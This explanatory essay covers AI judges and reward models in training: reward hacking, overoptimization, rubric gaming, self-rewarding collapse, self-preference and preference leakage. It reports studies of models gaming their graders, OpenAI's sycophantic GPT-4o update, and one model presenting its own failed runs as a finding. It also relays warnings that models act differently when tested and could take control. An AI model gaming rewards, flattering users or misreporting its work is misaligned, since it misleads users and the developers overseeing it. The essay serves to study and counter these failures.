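Rejecting a proof if any examination finds an error works better than an ordinary majority vote because a single real flaw is enough to invalidate a proof. If each examination finds a subtle error with probability 0.2, a majority of ten will almost certainly miss it, but at least one of the ten will find it 89 percent of the time. Repeated examinations still won't catch an error that the verifier never recognizes.

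The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Later systems have done better. Human experts graded the finished model's proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is less convincing, because the researchers' own verifier did the grading.

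### Unfamiliar text and the cost of thinking

Any reward model has to judge text unlike its training examples. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the assistant's writing becomes less and less like the replies the reward model learned from as the assistant is trained. Merely rewording a reply can also change its score.

Generative models should handle unfamiliar cases better than scalar ones, because they can reason about them. The evidence mostly supports this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, found that generative models did better than scalar ones on the hard cases in RM-Bench but worse on the easy ones. Liu and colleagues trained both types from the same base model with compatible data. The scalar model scored 66.7 percent to the generative model's 59.8 percent on questions with checkable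 answers, but 57.9 percent to 69.0 percent on another benchmark. The scalar model's accuracy depended much more on the kind of question, which is a serious weakness in a general-purpose judge.

Scalar reward models can perform nearly as well as generative ones with enough training data. In an evaluation by Wu and colleagues, the best scalar model averaged 83.2 percent on three benchmarks after training on 20 million comparisons, while their own generative model averaged 84.2 percent after training on 20,000. A team with a few hundred comparisons doesn't have enough data to train a scalar model to that level.

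But a generative judge writes hundreds of tokens for each verdict, while a scalar model needs a single step. If the shop trains on 10,000 requests with eight replies each, and the judge writes 500 tokens per reply, the total is 40 million tokens, or 200 million with five votes per reply.

Wu and colleagues tried to pay for reasoning only when it was needed. Their model first gives a quick verdict, the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its next word. If the two are close and the model also gives other words too much probability, it reasons in writing before deciding. For the version with 8 billion weights, the results were:

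| Mode | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quick verdicts only | 77.6% |
| Written reasoning every time | 84.2% |
| Reasoning only when unsure | 84.3% |

The mixed mode used 22.5 percent fewer tokens than always reasoning. It saved 39 percent on RewardBench, where many comparisons are easy, but only 6 percent on JudgeBench. A developer training an already strong assistant will mostly need to compare responses of similar quality, so the saving would probably be closer to 6 percent.

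Yuan and colleagues' judge reasons without writing words. It works through a short series of internal vectors, each standing for a piece of a written evaluation, and then gives its verdict. With five votes, it was 6.1 to 7 times faster than a judge that was trained on the same data but wrote out its reasoning, and slightly more accurate (69.0 versus 68.1 percent).

A separate model can turn the vectors back into text, but the researchers tested its accuracy on vectors derived from existing written evaluations, not on ones the judge had produced. The faster judge may therefore be harder to check for the fault in the bulleted-list example, where the verdict was right and only the written explanation revealed the problem.

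## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

With a faster judge, a developer can train an assistant against it for longer. This can make the assistant worse, because it learns whatever the judge rewards, including answers the judge rewards by mistake.

Suppose the shop's judge gives half a point too much to any reply that restates the whole refund policy. If one reply in ten does this in both last month's version and this month's, the bias adds 0.05 points to both averages and cancels out when the shop compares them. In reinforcement learning, however, a reply that restates the policy earns a higher reward than an equally good one that doesn't, so training makes such replies more common. Once every reply restates the policy, the average reward has risen by 0.45 points, but the replies are only longer, not more helpful to customers.

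Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias instead of the quality. But even a judge with no consistent bias overrates the answers it selects.

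### Picking the best of 16

Suppose the quality of an assistant's answers follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the judge's score is that quality plus an independent error, also normal with variance 1. Over 1,000 random answers, the average error is typically about 0.03, so the judge measures average quality very well.

Now let the judge pick the best of 16 answers. The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is above the mean by about

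1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5.

The share of this gain that is real quality is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)],

a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for errors of this kind. Here the share is one half. The winner is 1.25 points better than an average answer, and the judge overrates it by another 1.25. A perfect judge would have found an answer 1.77 points better.

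A judge's errors cancel out when its scores are averaged to measure quality, but when the same judge selects answers, the ones it overrates tend to win. Selection still helps, and if the errors are normally distributed, choosing from more answers always raises quality, though by less than the scores suggest.

### When large errors are too common

That result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Large errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. An error of 10 or more then occurs once in 100 answers, while a quality of 10 practically never occurs. An answer that scores far above the rest is therefore almost certainly an ordinary answer with a huge error. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers would score around 100 and be about as good as one picked at random.

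Developers usually try to limit such damage by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality, by occasionally giving an answer the judge hugely overrates. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty allows quality to keep rising.

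Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly close to a normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. But the models are old, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A reward with fixed limits, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, can't have heavy-tailed errors, but models still hack rubric scores.

### Reward overoptimization

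In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a model trains against an imperfect judge. Paying people to grade answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human graders. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the large one, then optimized a GPT-3 model against each smaller model by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

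The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. This is reward overoptimization. For best-of-n, the gain R in the large model's score closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it has all gone. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tried 60,000. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, held up better.

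Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers that have become unlike the ones the reward model learned from. If longer answers are usually better in its training data, the reward model learns to favor length, and optimization then makes answers longer well past the point where length helps. Independent normal errors in the score can't explain the fall, because quality would then keep rising with the score.

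*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 when training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also supply its own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each math problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one, without using an answer key.

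This can work because the correct answer is often more common than any single wrong one. If 40 percent of a model's answers to a problem are correct and the rest are spread over many mistakes, the most common answer is correct and training reinforces it. But if 20 percent are correct and 35 percent make the same mistake, training reinforces that mistake.

At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, it matched reinforcement learning that used the correct answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the correct answers kept improving the model.

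During the collapse, the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward because all 32 answers earn full reward when they agree.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, so checking it on a small set of problems with known answers, 1 percent of DAPO, was enough to decide when to stop. Taking the majority answers once from the original model, instead of updating them during training, kept training stable and gave similar results. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also avoided the collapse over three passes through the data. How often the model's answers agreed with each other was enough to identify the easy problems.

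### Training on rubrics

Rubrics should be harder to exploit than a single overall score, because each criterion is specific. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in some runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, for evaluation only.

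Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
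| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| Fall in overall quality, judged without the rubric, medical | 2.26 points | 0.95 points |
| Fall in overall quality, judged without the rubric, science | 1.65 points | 0.31 points |

Late in training, most of the apparent progress with the weaker judge was false. The judge made many more mistakes as training went on, though they were mostly of the same kinds. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, and the share of its new credits that were mistaken didn't grow.

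The last two rows, which use a 7-point scale, show the more worrying result, because quality fell even with the stronger judge. In the medical run, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

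The likely cause is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9 percent rewarded it for avoiding faults or being correct. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once and didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would help.

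In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline as training progressed. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they used both that judge and a held-out judge, which played no part in training, to grade the model's answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the score from the held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2 percent. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28 percent, while the training judge's score had risen to 72 percent. On science questions, the held-out judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent.

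The held-out judge may be too harsh, but a constant bias would lower its whole curve and couldn't make it fall while the training judge's curve rose. But its errors could change as the answers do. Part of the fall would then reflect a bias against the new style, so it's worth having people read some of the answers too.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

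The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the added reward probably made sycophancy worse.

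The extra signal came from people, so replacing model judges with human ones doesn't solve the problem. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, which is useful to measure but works poorly as the only training target.

OpenAI's tests also failed to stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. These trials rely on thumbs ratings, among other signals, so they partly measured what training had just optimized. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics are good.

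### Remedies

**Limiting drift.** A drift penalty slows the model's drift, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked no better than stopping early, because quality at a given amount of drift was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their settings. The developer still has to know when to stop, and the training judge's score won't show it. In the runs with the weaker judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the training score ended at or near its highest point, long after quality had peaked.

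They also propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares the probabilities the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer while the model is learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer can use this signal to see when the model has stopped learning the rubric, but not to find flaws in the rubric itself.

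**Using several judges.** In the best-of-16 example, averaging four judges with independent errors raises the winner's true advantage from 1.25 to 1.58 points, close to the 1.77 from a perfect judge. If half of the error variance is common to all the judges, averaging four raises it only to 1.39, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 1.44. Training will then mainly exploit the errors the judges share.

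Yang and colleagues tested a way to vary the target that takes fewer resources. At each step, they randomly left out 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's criteria, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. On science questions, this raised the held-out judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 percent. But the score still fell after its peak, to about 53 percent. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5 percent would have helped much more. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training starts, an approach that can be combined with the other methods.

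The shop could add a mechanical check by letting a program that looks up refunds overrule the judge. The judge would still make errors about tact, and training can also teach the model to exploit gaps in the checks themselves, such as those in incomplete unit tests.

**Refreshing the judge.** A developer can stop from time to time, collect new labels for the model's current answers and retrain the judge on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula for reinforcement learning that dividing training into k such rounds adds

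βd log k

to the final quality. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the benefit per round shrinks while every round needs new labels. Refreshing helps with answers that have become unfamiliar to the judge, but it doesn't remove the loss from random errors. The estimate also assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which the researchers didn't test.

The new labels have to come from a reliable source. In the majority-vote experiment, the model being trained in effect refreshed its own judge at every step, and keeping the old labels was more stable.

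**Keeping a judge out of training.** A held-out judge is the best alarm of the five, since it revealed the decline in both rubric studies. Yang and colleagues used theirs only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. A held-out judge that uses the same faulty rubric as the training judge will approve the same bad answers, as the panel did, so it should also compare answers without the rubric.

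A held-out judge also gradually becomes an optimization target as it is used to select models. Using it to choose among 30 saved versions of one model does little harm. If the versions were equally good and random error typically moved each version's average score by half a point, the chosen version would look about a point better than it is. But a team that uses the same judge to choose among hundreds of training runs over a year is optimizing against it, though more slowly than if it trained against the judge directly.

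### Can developers keep this under control?

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began by warning of a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Part of the concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano also said that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

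In the experiments above, models stumbled on answers that a judge overrated, and training reinforced them. A model that instead deliberately works out what its graders want could also satisfy a held-out judge. Gao and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, writing that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward on purpose and that their formulas might stop working for models that are.

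Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that careful engineering can contain the problem. Wahi spent months running systems, mostly for reviewing contracts and other legal documents, in which one model rewrites another's instructions and a judge helps decide which changes to keep. Wahi agrees that such systems exploit a judge's errors, but considers model judges the only practical way to assess meaning at scale. Wahi therefore proposes making the judge's verdicts advisory. No component can both propose and apply a change, and a failed mechanical check always overrides the judge's approval.

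The result that a stronger judge kept false credits from growing also supports this view. But Wahi's test sets had at most 100 cases, and the systems changed written instructions, which a person can read before accepting them, unlike the billions of weights that reinforcement learning changes.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview introduced by Patel (2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. The disagreement is about later models. Every remedy here needs a person or program that can recognize a bad answer when the training judge can't, and Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a system far more capable than the people checking it.

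## When the generator and the judge are related

A second judge can catch what the first one misses only if the two make different mistakes. Models from one developer, or models trained on one another's output, probably give high scores to similar writing and miss similar errors. The same problem arises when a judge is related to the model it grades. If the shop uses one model to write its practice dialogues and to grade the assistant trained on them, a high grade may mean that the assistant serves customers well, or only that it writes in a style the judge scores highly.

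People often call all of this self-preference, but it covers four different problems, and each needs its own test.

| Problem | What happens | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A judge favors its own answers beyond what their quality warrants | Compare its votes for its own answers with its votes for equally good answers from another model |
| Family preference | A judge favors answers from other models in its family, such as a smaller version | Keep the answers fixed and compare judges from inside and outside the family |
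| Preference leakage | A judge favors a student trained on data from the judge or a relative | Train identical students on different generators' data, then swap the judges |
| Shared errors | The generator makes a mistake and the judge doesn't notice | Collect answers known to be wrong and compare how often related and unrelated judges accept them |

A judge can share a generator's errors without favoring its outputs. If it mistakenly counts a 30-day refund window from delivery, it will approve a late refund no matter which model granted it.

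### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer proves little, because a strong model's answers often deserve to win. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of three outside models. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, it gave itself 52.3 percent of the wins, while Llama gave Qwen only 50.0 percent. That looks like bias until one sees that the outside judges gave Qwen 54.5 percent. (They agreed with people on 74 of 100 comparisons, so the figure is a rough guide to what Qwen deserved.)

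Small models looked much worse by this measure. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave itself 41.7 points too much, compared with 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion weights. But a judge that can't tell which answer is better will also seem to favor itself. If a is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win, w is how often the judge picks that answer when it is worse, and r is how often it picks it when it is better, then

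bias = (1 − a)w − a(1 − r).

A judge that flips a coin has w = r = 0.5, so its measured bias is 0.5 − a. If a tiny model's answers should beat a much larger model's 8 percent of the time, and the tiny model judges by coin flip, its measured bias is 42 points, about what Chen and colleagues found for the smallest Qwen model.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competing one and measured the probability that the judge chose its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to that competitor, and measured the probability that the judge chose the replacement. The question was just as hard for the judge, but neither answer was its own. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities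 as self-preference.

They reran four earlier experiments this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference was left, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The average hides large differences, as these examples show:

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
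|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, math | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU exam | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU exam | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

On MMLU, the excess for Qwen 2.5 models rose from 2.8 points with 3 billion weights to 19.3 points with 72 billion. Chen and colleagues had concluded that larger models are less biased. Both findings can be right, because Chen and colleagues counted every comparison, while Roytburg and colleagues counted only those in which the judge's own answer was worse. For example, a strong model might have the better answer in 90 percent of comparisons, and pick its own answer 95 percent of the time when it is better and 65 percent of the time when it is worse. Its overall bias would be 0.1 × 0.65 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 2 points, but it would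 still miss most of its own failures, which a developer needs a judge to find.

The control is imperfect because two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad, and another model's wrong answer may be more persuasive than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but noisier results when they required both models to have given the same wrong answer. The 10.4 percent is a rough average over a particular set of older models, so it is weak evidence about any one judge.

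*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models on answers of nearly equal quality. Two outside judges scored every answer, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. The results ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favored their own answers, and nine significantly favored those of other models.

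However, this baseline uses different answers. If every judge prefers LongCat's answers more often than their scores suggest, LongCat will seem to favor itself even if it is only judging as the others do. Ruling that out would require other judges' verdicts on the same pairs.

### Judges from the same family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare the families' answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers. The table shows the share of its comparisons that each family won, counting half a win when the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

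| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

When different judges score the same answers, judges from all four families favor their own family's answers. Adding human verdicts as a control for quality made almost no difference to this result. Comparing one judge's scores across families is less reliable because it mostly measures the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62 percent and the other families' answers 46 percent on average, a gap of 16 points, while the same gap for Yi was almost zero. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

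Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they assigned to other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured effect by 61 percent. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the effect, because whatever makes a text predictable could also make it good.

The average preference was 6.7 points. The median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard judged by a model, was 1.09 points. The two scales aren't identical, but a family preference of this size could easily reorder closely matched models.

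### Preference leakage

A Mistral model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers learns to write like GPT-4o, even though it belongs to a different model family. If GPT-4o judges that model, it may reward its own style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem and studied three ways a generator and a judge can be related. They can be the same model, they can belong to the same family, or one can inherit from the other by being a fine-tuned version of it or by training on its output.

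In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, so the three students differed only in their teacher. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The teachers then judged the students against each other on two sets of open-ended questions.

For each student, let w₁ be its win rate according to its own teacher and w₂ its win rate according to its rival's teacher. With m as the average of the two, the preference leakage score is

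(w₁ − m) / m,

averaged over both students. If the students are evenly matched, a score of 24 percent means that each teacher gives its own student about 62 percent of the wins, while the rival's teacher gives that student 38 percent.

| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
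| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it is close to zero when both have the same bias, as well as when neither is biased. The last row therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are unbiased. A high score also can't show which judge is biased.

With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was higher the more closely the judge and generator were related. It was 23.6 percent when they were the same model and 19 to 22 percent when the generator had trained on the judge's output. It fell to 8.9 percent when the judge was a close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o's student, and to 2.8 percent when it was an older relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Worse judging by older models may explain part of that last drop, since random verdicts also push the score toward zero.

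The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2 percent when the teachers only chose between existing answers and the students trained on those choices, so students seem to pick up most of the bias by imitating the teacher's text. Mixing in human-written examples or other models' answers reduced the leakage in proportion to the amount added, but Li and colleagues found no share of generated data below which it disappeared.

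The judges could hardly identify which answers came from their own students. A small classifier trained to do this picked the right student out of three 82 percent of the time, so the answers did contain detectable patterns from the teacher. As with subliminal learning, checking the content of the training examples won't reveal the problem. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, which suggests that tone and rhythm cause much of the bias. Leakage was weakest on math questions, where style matters least.

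Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT models' outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three models are too few to support a general conclusion.

### Shared errors and panels of judges

A developer can rewrite answers to remove a teacher's style, but this doesn't correct mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra, asked to review the report, might well accept that finding.

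Models from different developers can share errors too, since they train on much of the same web text. Awuni and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025), which found that judges favor models that function similarly to them. A judge from a different company is therefore not necessarily independent of the generator.

This limits what a panel can add. Suppose two judges each accept 10 percent of wrong answers, and the developer keeps only answers that both accept. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of wrong answers get through. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

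0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 percent.

For averages, a standard formula says that n equally good judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a 2026 paper by Kohli that Awuni and colleagues also cite, found that correlated errors make panels less diverse than they look. By this formula, nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and then even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3. Iyengar's math problems, on which most of the judges often made the same mistake, show the same difficulty.

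A panel works better against family preference. With one judge from each of the four families, Gemma's relative adds about 2.1 points to Gemma's average and Llama's relative adds about 0.9 to Llama's, so an advantage of 8.4 points shrinks to little more than one. But the panel's balance matters, and Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge related to one of the two candidates gave a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5 percent of comparisons. Some of those differences come from position bias and ordinary disagreement rather than favoritism.

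### One model in both roles

Using one model as both generator and judge can also be an advantage. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights to judge math solutions before training it to write them. The solutions came from the model itself and a smaller one, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each problem. The model earned a reward when its verdict matched the known answer. It trained for 145 steps on judging and then 105 on solving problems, while a comparison model spent all 250 steps on solving problems.

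| Training | Math accuracy | Tokens per math answer | Accuracy in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% |
| Both mixed together, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% |

In math, the model needed both kinds of training, and learning to judge first also made its answers much shorter. It used words such as "but" and "wait" less often, which suggests that it abandoned fewer attempts halfway. Outside math, learning to judge was enough for nearly all the improvement. Duo and colleagues argue that a model has to recognize good reasoning before it can produce it efficiently. The results fit this, though the mixed version did just as well in math without learning to judge first.

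Known answers decided whether each verdict was right here, so the model's own opinion never served as the reward. A self-rewarding model instead writes several answers to a request, grades them itself without known answers, and trains on those grades. This needs no outside judge, and the model can get better at judging as it gets better at generating.

When a model grades only its own answers for training, self-preference does little harm, because overrating all of the answers doesn't change their ranking. It becomes a problem if the training set also includes answers from people or other models, since the model may discard better answers in favor of its own. Shared errors are as harmful as usual, because training reinforces any mistake the model makes both when answering and when grading, as in the majority-vote experiment by Shafayat and colleagues.

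### What it costs to separate the roles

Using outside models as judges is cheap. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81, about two cents per score, to have two models that weren't among the 20 being tested score 2,000 answers. They estimate that having three people score each answer, at two to three minutes each and $25 an hour, would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. The judges weren't completely separate from the tested models, because one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from Google, which also made two of the models being tested.

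The larger drawback of using an unrelated judge is that the best one available may be weaker. Suppose one assistant is 4 points better than another, and the shop can choose between two judges. The stronger judge is related to the worse assistant. It preserves 80 percent of the real difference but adds 7 points to its relative's score, so it puts the worse assistant ahead by 3.8 points. The weaker judge preserves only half of the difference but favors neither assistant, so it puts the better one ahead by 2 points. To detect that difference as reliably as an unbiased version of the stronger judge would, the shop needs about 2.6 times as many transcripts, or (0.8/0.5)². The shop can collect more transcripts, but a company with the leading model may have no outside judge that can follow its hardest answers.

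A developer who has to keep a related judge can reduce its bias. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then go with the majority of those choices. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent and required only a new prompt. Li and colleagues got a larger reduction in preference leakage by using a held-out set of examples to adjust the judge's scores. The difference between the judge's rates of error in favor of related models and against them fell from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

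Sometimes a developer can't tell whether two models are related, because companies rarely disclose what their models trained on. Even if the shop buys its generator from one company and its judge from another, the second company may have trained the judge on the generator's output. The shop's employee should therefore still grade some transcripts from each version of the assistant without seeing the judge's verdicts.
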